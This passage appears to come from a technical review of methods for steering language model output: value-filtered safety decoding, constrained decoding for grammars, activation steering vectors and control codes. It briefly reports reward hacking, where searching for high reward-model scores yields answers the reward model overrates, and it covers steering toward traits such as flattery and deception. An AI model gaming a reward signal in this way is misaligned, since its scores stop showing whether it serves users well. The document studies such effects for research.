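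Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, set a threshold *c* on the value itself, where *V* is the chance that the finished answer will be safe. The decoder draws tokens from the model's own distribution and accepts the first one whose value is at least *c*. If no token in a batch reaches *c*, it takes the one with the highest value. With *c* = 0.4 in the three-token example, the decoder rejects A, and the probabilities of B and C rise to 0.75 and 0.25, keeping the same ratio. When every likely token meets the threshold, the model writes as it normally would.

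This makes it possible to limit unnecessary interventions. For a prompt that the model answers safely with probability *p*, the share of safe answers that the filter would alter is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.3, the limit is about 5 percent. The proof requires exact values, so in practice Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe answers. The limit applies only to changes in safe answers and does not restrict how many unsafe ones get through.

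On PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of safety-related prompts, 93.5 percent of the filtered answers were harmless, compared with 79.5 percent for controlled decoding and 76 percent for the unsteered model. These figures make the comparison look clearer than it is, because the filter's setting allowed it to alter up to 85 percent of safe answers, while controlled decoding ran at the lowest strength the researchers tried elsewhere. The same Llama model labelled the value function's training data and judged the final answers, so the filter may have learned some of that judge's mistakes.

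### The costs of stronger guidance

Guidance slows generation because it adds computation at every token it affects. PPLM needs several extra passes through the network, DExperts runs three models, and ARGS runs a reward model on every candidate token. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' tests, ARGS took 29.5 seconds per answer with 10 candidates per token and 54.7 seconds with 20, with no improvement in average reward.

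Stronger guidance also amplifies errors in the estimates. When Hu and colleagues steered every token, two Qwen3 models answered general instructions considerably worse as the guidance got stronger. By steering fewer tokens, they could use stronger guidance without this loss.

Reward models learn from a limited set of human choices, and a search for high scores tends to find answers that the models overrate, a problem known as reward hacking. As Wang, Lin and colleagues increased the strength of ARGS on Qwen3-8B, the average reward kept rising, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40 percent. Capping the reward of each token at 2 prevented this drop, although the average reward was lower. A cap works by limiting how far steering can move the model. If all rewards lie between 0 and *B*, the odds between two answers can change by a factor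 of at most $e^{B/\beta}$.

A cap does not make the reward model more accurate, and there is often no agreed standard to correct it against. Wang, Lin and colleagues had two public reward models, both trained on human preferences, rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The models disagreed on 40 percent of the pairs of answers. They chose the same best answer for only 20 percent of the prompts, so best-of-10 sampling would return different answers to the other 80 percent depending on which model a developer used.

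## Forcing output to obey a grammar or format

Programs that read a language model's output often need it in an exact form. For example, one missing bracket can make a file unreadable in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Because a program can check form token by token, a decoder can block every token that would break the rules. This is called constrained decoding, or masking. Steering the model toward well-formed text would still leave some errors.

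### Masking invalid tokens

The rules usually take the form of a context-free grammar, which builds strings from parts that can contain further parts, such as brackets within brackets. Each new token takes four steps:

1. A parser, a program that analyses text according to the grammar, updates its record of the text so far, such as which brackets are still open.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it checks whether adding that token would leave the beginning of at least one valid string.
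3. The decoder sets the probability of every token that fails the check to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
4. The decoder draws a token from the result. It can end the text only where the text is already a complete valid string.

If *x* is the text so far and *L* is the set of valid strings, the allowed tokens, as *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines them, are

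$$A(x) = \{v : xvy \in L \text{ for some } y\}$$

Suppose the output must be a JSON object or list, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5, "{" 0.3 and "[" 0.2. The mask removes "Sure", and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

The check can be slow, and its speed depends on how the grammar is written. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) compares two grammars that both allow any string of the letters a and b and produce identical masks. A parser that tracks every possible analysis does a fixed amount of work per token with one grammar, but with the other the work grows with the square of the text's length.

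Alpay and Senturk also prove that every finished output is valid. The guarantee does not cover text that stops early, for example at a length limit, and it concerns only form. A grammar can require a field called "diagnosis" but cannot make the diagnosis true, sensible or harmless. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) describe how gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered mathematics problems in XML, another data format. Under the mask, it sometimes produced valid XML with no answer in the answer field, only text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

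### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking also changes how probable the valid strings are relative to one another. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, while one that starts with 1 can continue in any way. That makes 17 valid strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model that chooses every digit at random gives each string a probability of 1/32, so if we discarded its invalid outputs, each valid string would have a probability of 1/17.

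With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, because both digits are allowed. After a 0, the mask allows only zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings gets 1/32. Without the mask, the model would follow a first 0 with four more zeros only 1 time in 16, but masking doesn't account for this.

The same thing happens in ordinary code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) asked a model to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the programming library PyTorch. The model gave the outdated name `matrix_rank` a probability of 57.44 percent, the correct `linalg.matrix_rank` 19.21 percent, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, 0.20 percent. Masking made `matrix_power` the most probable result, at 57.70 percent, while the correct name rose only to 20.12 percent. The parser had to allow "matrix" because some valid names begin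 that way, and by the time it could rule out "rank", the model gave little probability to any other continuation. Discarding invalid names and trying again would give the correct name at least 45 percent, because it originally had 19.21 of the at most 42.56 percent that went to valid names.

But discarding invalid outputs is slow when valid ones are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of the 500 test files that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for a database program were valid.

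### The exact correction

Let *h*(*x*) be the chance that the model, writing freely from *x*, ends with a valid string. The right probability for the next token *v* is

$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

This is the rule for steering toward an attribute, with validity as the attribute. In the binary example, *h* is 17/32 before the first digit, which gives:

| First digit | Model's probability | *h* after the digit | With masking | Exact |
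|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 |

Masking gives the exact result only if *h* is the same after every allowed token, as Alpay and Senturk prove.

As with other attributes, this chance is hard to compute. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that computing it for context-free grammars in general is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems such as logic puzzles. The problem is still #P-hard even if the model gives each token a fixed probability regardless of context.

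For small grammars, they could compute *h* and measure the distortion. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. This distance is 0.44 in the binary example. With Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings and reached 0.996 for nested brackets. The bracket case is extreme because the model wrote a valid string only about once in ten million attempts, so the relative probabilities it gives those strings may not be worth preserving.

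### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts at once, called particles, and gives each a weight that corrects for the mask. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps until all the texts are complete:

1. Extend each particle by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before rescaling.
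3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of particles in proportion to weight, so that promising texts are copied and poor ones disappear.

In the binary example, a particle that starts with 1 keeps a weight of 1, while one that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each of the next four digits and ends at 1/16. If five particles start with each digit, the share of 00000 is (5/16)/(5/16 + 5), which is exactly 1/17. With only ten particles, the split will often be uneven and the estimate rough.

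The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on the whole vocabulary, such as executing a partial program. Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles on four tasks. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where the score measures how drug-like the result is:

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
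| Free generation | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking with corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Full method with extra checks | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the distortion alone helped modestly on two tasks and not at all on planning goals. Most of the gain came from resampling and the extra checks. For data science code, the check ran the code on each task's test cases to find runtime errors. The same test cases determined the score, so free generation was at a disadvantage. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model still has to write ten texts instead of one.

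### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with one valid text and revises it repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues cut the current text *w* at a random point and use masking to write a new ending, which gives a candidate *w′*. They accept the candidate with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

and otherwise keep *w*. Here *P* is the model's own probability of the whole text and *q* is the probability of proposing one text from the other. The exact target divides *P* by the total probability of all valid strings, which nobody can compute, but this total appears above and below the line and cancels.

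Suppose the method always rewrites the whole binary string. Masking proposes 00000 with probability 1/2 and each other valid string with probability 1/32, so the chain always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move back with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one step and 0.10 after three, and it approaches 1/17, or 0.059. Every intermediate text is valid, so the user can stop at any time.

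On problems in formal languages, ten steps of MCMC reduced divergence from the model's distribution by a factor of about 5 compared with masking when the method rewrote the whole text, and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when it kept part of it. The researchers also used the outputs as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. With 100 files from ten-step MCMC, the fuzzer reached 33.7 percent of the code branches in the database program SQLite, compared with 28.3 percent with files from masking. However, of the three MCMC versions, the one with the best coverage had the highest divergence, so coverage did not depend only on how closely the outputs matched the model's distribution. Ten steps can also require ten more generations per output.

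### Backtracking

Li and colleagues' method, AdapTrack, returns to an earlier token when the parser rules out a likely continuation. It first assumes that *h* is 1 for all unexplored text, then lowers the estimate as it finds invalid tokens. In the matrix example, ruling out "rank" reduces the corrected probability of "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. The method then keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 1 in 110, and otherwise replaces it, most likely with the start of "linalg". Li and colleagues prove that the result has the right proportions among the strings explored so far, but not among all valid strings.

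They tested it on 1,000 samples of real code that had to be completed with the new name of a renamed function. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B completed 21.7 percent correctly without constraints, 35.6 percent with masking and 49.3 percent with backtracking. These problems were chosen to show the fault. On HumanEval, a general programming test, the figures were 65.4, 64.2 and 69.2 percent. On a synthetic set of function names, backtracking needed about 20 percent more model runs than masking in one setting and 60 percent more in a harder one.

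### Learning the correction from the parser

A parser's record of the text contains clues about *h*. For example, after the letters "bv" in one of Özgü and colleagues' grammars, only three operators remain possible. Their method, SHIM, has the model write 1,000 texts freely for each grammar. It records the parser's state at every token and whether the finished text was valid, then trains a small classifier to predict validity from the state and the next token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of this prediction to the logits of the allowed tokens, so the output is still guaranteed to have valid form.

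On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, Mistral-7B's output diverged from the exact distribution by an average of 0.165 with masking, 0.038 with SHIM's simpler classifier, and 0.351 with ASAp, an earlier method that learns from the dead ends in its previous outputs. Each output took 2.97 seconds with masking, 2.52 with SHIM, and 16.62 with ASAp. SHIM may be faster than masking because it avoids tokens that force long endings. ASAp had only 100 outputs to learn from and can need thousands, so the comparison somewhat favors SHIM. On four database queries, SHIM did better than masking on three and worse on the one that combined several tables.

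SHIM also depends on the model writing some valid texts unaided. Its 1,000 training texts would include about four valid ones at the rate of 2 in 500 that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues observed. Looking one token ahead needs no training, but Nie and colleagues found that it reduced distortion by only 14 percent for nested brackets and could increase distortion for JSON. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself with the mask switched on, rewarding it for complete outputs.

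### Do format restrictions harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that restricting a model's output format, particularly by constrained decoding, can make its reasoning worse, though it improved accuracy in classification. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They tested six open models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, in four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7 percent when a mask also enforced it. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that had a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

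Most of the loss therefore comes from asking for a format in the prompt. The mask accounts for less of it, but five of the six models did worse with the mask than without it. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. One of them, gpt-5.4-nano, still lost 59 points of accuracy in mathematics when a mask enforced XML. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output covered mainly JSON.

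Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend masking by proving that it cannot lower the probability of the right answer when the prompt and reasoning are fixed. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* of that answer. Masking divides the answer's probability by every $Z_t$, and since no $Z_t$ exceeds 1, the probability cannot fall. This result does not rule out the distortion. In the binary example, masking leaves the probability of 10110 at 1/32, although the exact correction would raise it to 1/17.

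The proof also requires the grammar to allow the right answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, StarCoder2 solved 56.7 percent of the problems in MBPP, another programming test, without masking and 52.1 percent with it. They attribute the drop to limitations of the program that checked the code. If the mask also covers the reasoning, it can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that this could help or hurt.

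In their experiments on open models, masking matched or beat free generation when the prompt and format were the same. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. When a second model extracted the answer from the first one's reasoning, a mask that required exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7 to 66.1 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8 to 89.9 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The four-letter rule reflects a fact about the answer as well as its format, and rules of this kind brought more consistent gains than rules about format alone.

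The two groups also scored answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted a right answer as wrong if a program could not extract it from the required format. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer elsewhere in the text, so the mask's increase in valid outputs, from 56 to 92 percent, added little to its score. Lee and colleagues' scoring tests reasoning better, while Nguyen and colleagues' is more relevant to applications where software can't read a malformed answer.

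Both studies found that it helps to let the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards. In 72 comparisons by Lee and colleagues, reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in 2. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a single-call version that switches the mask on only after the reasoning, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

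## Steering by changing internal activations

A grammar can guarantee valid JSON but can't define a cheerful tone. Researchers can push a model toward such a trait by adding a fixed "steering vector" to its activations while it runs. PPLM also changes activations, but it computes a new change for every token, whereas a steering vector needs only one calculation beforehand and then adds almost no computation.

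### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts with two sets of texts that differ in one trait. Researchers run the model on every text, record the residual stream *h* at one layer, and subtract the two averages:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

When the model later processes a new prompt, they replace *h* at that layer with $h + m\,d$. The number *m* sets the strength, and a negative *m* pushes away from the trait.

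Suppose the stream had only two entries. Two cheerful texts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two gloomy ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so *d* is (3, 0). The second entry of *d* is 0 because the two sets have the same average there, even though the gloomy texts differ. With *m* = 0.5, steering moves (1, 2) to (2.5, 2).

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient source of texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. One copy of the question ends with the impatient answer and the other with the patient one. A single pair also differs in irrelevant ways, such as the letter of the answer, so researchers average over many pairs. In Braun's tests, about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most cases. A function vector is similar but encodes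 a demonstrated task instead of a trait.

### Concepts as directions

The method assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and that the stream is roughly a sum of such directions:

$$h = \sum_i \beta_i d_i$$

Here $\beta_i$ measures how strongly concept *i* is present. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If the directions are nearly at right angles, changing one concept has little effect on the others.

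Suppose the rest of the network makes the log odds of showing the trait a linear function of the stream, $w \cdot h + k$, for some fixed vector *w* and constant *k*. Adding $m\,d$ to the stream then adds $m\,(w \cdot d)$ to the log odds. If *w* is (0.5, 0) and *d* is (3, 0), the log odds rise by 1.5*m*. The rise is proportional to *m* and is the same for every prompt.

The evidence for the assumption is mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect the model's behaviour. It also cites researchers who found concepts that networks encode nonlinearly or across several dimensions.

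### A joint law for demonstrations and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues combine this assumption with Bayesian updating. In their account, steering changes the prior odds of a behaviour, and demonstrations add evidence for it. On a log scale the two effects add up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

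The symbols have these meanings:

- *p* is the probability that the model shows the behaviour.
- *m* is the steering strength, and *a* is the effect of one unit of it.
- *b* is the log odds of the behaviour with no steering and no demonstrations.
- *N* is the number of demonstrations, and $\gamma$ sets how much evidence they provide.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further demonstrations lose value.

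In practice, later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the contribution of the *n*-th demonstration shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, so the total contribution of *N* demonstrations grows roughly as $N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0, every demonstration would count equally.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side passes zero. If $am + b$ is negative, this happens at

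$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Take *a* = 1, *b* = −4, $\gamma$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, so that the log odds are $m - 4 + \sqrt{N}$. Without steering, the switch comes at 16 demonstrations. With *m* = 2 it comes at 4, and with *m* = −2 at 36. The table gives the probability of the behaviour:

| Demonstrations | *m* = −2 | *m* = 0 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
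| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Sudden shifts follow from the same formula. With no demonstrations, raising *m* from −2 to 0 adds less than two percentage points to the probability. With 16 demonstrations, the same change adds 38 points. Someone who tested the vector only on short prompts could conclude that it has almost no effect, and then see a large change on longer ones.

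### How well the law predicts averages

Bigelow and colleagues tested the law mainly on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the rest, so a general preference for "yes" could not be mistaken for the persona. The demonstrations were earlier questions with the persona's answers.

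For each model and persona, they varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts at each setting. They then fitted *a*, *b*, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to these averages. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths and used the remaining data to predict the results at the omitted strengths.

| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for switch points |
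|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |

They also tried a task without personas, in which they swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" and had the model label sentences from financial news. The model needed many more demonstrations here, but the law's predictions still had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's probabilities. For traits that models already show fairly often, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

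The switch points test the equation more strictly than the averages do. The models adopted the personas after few demonstrations, so many of the averages are close to 1, and any curve that levels off near 1 would fit them. Still, predicting the switch at steering strengths left out of the fit is a success for an equation with four constants.

The fit is weaker evidence that steering changes a prior, because the equation has the form of an ordinary logistic regression and would look the same if steering counted as extra evidence. Bigelow and colleagues prefer to interpret steering as a change in the prior because it should have the same effect whatever the prompt contains.

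The law also holds only for moderate steering strengths. The trend was regular for *m* between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 0.5, the chance level for a yes-or-no question, even after many demonstrations. Steering also worked well in only one or a few layers of each model, and it had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

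### Single prompts that move the wrong way

Braun's experiments show that a vector that works on average often pushes individual prompts in the wrong direction, so steering does not add the same amount to the log odds of every prompt. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the personality and attitudes of an AI assistant. For each set, Braun made a vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 with *m* = 1, and used 500 other questions to measure the change in the log odds of the answer that matched the trait over the alternative.

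The vectors had the intended effect on average, but the log odds fell on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3 percent in the best set to 50 percent in the worst. A vector with no systematic effect would also lower the log odds about half the time, so a share of 50 percent doesn't mean that the vector reversed the trait. Braun also counted falls too small to change the answer. But a third is far too high if all prompts are supposed to move in the same direction.

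These failures are compatible with the good fits, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages. Suppose the trait's answer has a probability of 0.5 on each of ten prompts, and steering raises it to 0.8 on seven and lowers it to 0.3 on three. The average rises to 0.65, and a smooth curve can describe that rise very well even though steering had the wrong effect on three prompts. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their law fits averages better than raw data.

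They had also chosen tasks on which they expected demonstrations and steering to work well, whereas Braun's 36 sets include behaviours that earlier researchers had found hard to steer. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore a poor guide to how well a vector for an arbitrary trait would work.

### Can geometry predict the failures?

Braun looked for warning signs in the activations used to make each vector. One is that the differences between paired activations point in different directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), which average to (2, 0). Two other pairs give (1, 2) and (1, −2), which average to (1, 0). All four differences are equally long, but the second two mostly cancel out, so their average describes neither of them well. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets, and more than four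 times as long in the least steerable ones.

The other sign is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. Braun measured this with the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the groups' average positions along the direction and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart, standard deviations of 0.5 give an index of 4 and hardly any overlap, while standard deviations of 2 give an index of 1 and a lot of it. Both agreement and separation were associated with larger effects and fewer prompts moving the wrong way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis, that reliability depends on how strongly the two sets of activations are separated.

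However, better agreement did not improve steering when Braun changed the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more closely, and ten pairs were then often enough for a stable vector, but the resulting vectors performed only about as well as the others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for every type of prompt, between 29 and 43 percent of samples moved the wrong way. Agreement may therefore help identify which behaviours are hard to steer, but increasing it may not make them easier to steer.

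*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such warning sign across 50 behaviours. The distance between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.05 with the strength of the trait in the steered output. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Bas and Novak did not divide the distance by the spread within each group, so widely scattered examples could get a high value. They also measured success by the final strength of the trait, which depends partly on how strongly the model shows it without steering.

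### Concepts that the output cannot read

Billa proposes a different check, for concepts with a one-word answer, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the final matrix that normally produces the logits. The direct reading is the share of prompts for which the right word comes out on top. Billa also trains a small network to correct the stream before applying the matrix, which gives a corrected reading. The two readings distinguish three cases:

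- If even the corrected reading is low, the layer doesn't yet contain the concept, and Billa expects no steering method to work there.
- If only the corrected reading is high, the concept is present in a form that the output matrix cannot use. A difference of averages fails, though a nonlinear method might succeed.
- If the direct reading is high, a difference of averages works.

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest direct reading at any layer correlated strongly with the largest gain in the target word's probability (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model). Part of this correlation comes from concepts with neither a direct reading nor a steering effect. Among concepts with a direct reading above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the models, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

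The check explains why steering at the middle layer, a common choice, can fail. When Billa steered Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, from London toward Paris at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13 had no effect. In another test, a trained classifier could tell target answers from others with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. A layer can separate the groups well and still be a poor place to steer, because later layers may not use the direction that separates them.

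Two concepts had a fair direct reading but hardly responded to steering. The vector for odd and even numbers did not point toward the word "odd", which ranked 13,440th when Billa converted the vector into scores for words. The gender vector did point toward "she", and Billa suggests that there was little room for improvement because "she" already had a probability of about 0.4. This explanation seems incomplete, since a probability of 0.4 still leaves plenty of room to increase.

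Persona vectors suggest a further limit. In Billa's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, direct readings stayed at zero for at least the first 70 percent of the layers, but persona vectors worked best at layer 12 of the same 32-layer design. A trait that affects many kinds of answer may act through later layers without pointing at any particular word. Billa tested mostly single-word answers and leaves longer outputs largely to future work.

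### Traits and knowledge

Bas and Novak compared steering with a short instruction of the form "You are…" in Llama 3.1 8B. Their 50 behaviours included personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They made each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
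|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change the model's manner but cannot supply the facts that an identity requires. The model evidently has enough information about Marie Curie, since the instruction worked, so the vector may just fail to make the model use it. But they steered at only one layer, and Billa's results on factual answers suggest that a later layer might have worked better.

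The order of the other categories is less certain. In a separate experiment on steering strength, stock characters and matters of style reached the highest scores, and personality traits peaked lower. Public figures came last in both comparisons.

The steering strength, *m*, affected the results in every category. As *m* grew, the trait score typically rose to a peak and then fell, while answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. This resembles the breakdown that Bigelow and colleagues saw outside their range of moderate strengths. A likely reason, which Braun discusses, is that a large addition moves the activations into a region that the later layers were not trained on. Vectors made from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

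Averaged over all trials, steering scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while instructions scored about 80 and about 88. These averages may overstate how much steering harms relevance and coherence at a well-chosen strength, because the trials appear to include settings far beyond the peak.

### Damage to fluency and ability

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods across their whole range of strengths. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary requests, and GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures covered side effects, including losses in fluency, relevance, general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness.

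No method that changes activations expressed the concept more strongly than an instruction did without also causing more damage on average. The table shows three of the methods on the smaller model. All figures are changes on the scale from 0 to 2, and the last two columns are averages for requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, other languages |
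|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Steering with the plain difference of averages reduced fluency nearly as much as it strengthened the concept. In other languages, the gain was almost unchanged, but the loss of fluency roughly doubled. A-PSR trains its vectors and adjusts the steering strength at every token. It expressed the concept more strongly than the instruction did and kept the text fluent, but its answers drifted further from the request. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this task, because the concept often has nothing to do with what the user asked.

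The ranking does not depend much on how one weighs the side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. In more than 99.8 percent of them, no other method beat the instruction on both the concept and the side effects. When the weights favoured only a few measures, the figure was still about 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger.

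Some weak vectors slightly improved the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses. A general disturbance of the network would not depend on direction, so the added concept probably overlaps with something the model uses to answer the questions. This overlap would conflict with the idea that concepts lie at right angles to each other, in which case steering one would not affect the others.

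A different choice of layer might narrow the gap between steering and instructions. The single-layer methods all used layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger. Billa measured the ratio of the gain in the target word's probability to the disturbance on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer with the best direct reading and 0.09 at the middle layer.

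## Control through training

Decoding methods and steering vectors control a finished model's output each time it runs. Developers can also build in control beforehand by labelling the training text, training extra input vectors or changing the model's weights.

### Control codes

Text in a training collection usually comes with information about its source, such as a web address or the name of a forum. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, used this information as labels. They trained a model with 1.63 billion weights from scratch on 140 GB of text and put a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews", in front of every sequence. The model learned to predict each next token as usual, but with the code *c* in view:

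$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

The model therefore learns the distribution of text with a given label directly and needs no separate classifier during generation. The user picks the code. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a frightening story with the horror code and continued with "is a tool and this one does the job well" with the review code. Users can also add a star rating, combine codes, or invent a web address whose date and subject guide the text.

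CTRL's users cannot add a new control code without training the model further. When Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL on seven topics, two of them, military and space, had no matching code. A code also stands for everything typical of its source, so a user who wants text on a forum's subject also gets the forum's style.

### Learned prefixes

Prefix-tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains vectors placed before the input. Li and Liang (2021) used it in *Prefix-Tuning* for tasks such as turning "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into a sentence. Given pairs of an input *x* and a desired output *y*, training adjusts the vectors to maximise $\log p(y \mid \text{prefix}, x)$. Fine-tuning has the same objective but adjusts the weights. The prefix, ten positions long by default, supplies keys and values at every layer, and later tokens attend to them as if they came from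 real words.

A trained prefix with 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model did about as well as full fine-tuning at describing tables. On news summaries, it scored 35.05 for overlap with a reference summary, compared with 37.25 for fine-tuning. With little training data, the prefix did better than fine-tuning on average at both tasks.

Prompt tuning is simpler and adds vectors only at the input layer. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that it matches full fine-tuning once models have billions of weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) puts the threshold at about 10 billion and notes that an 11-billion-weight model did equally well with 5 or 150 vectors.

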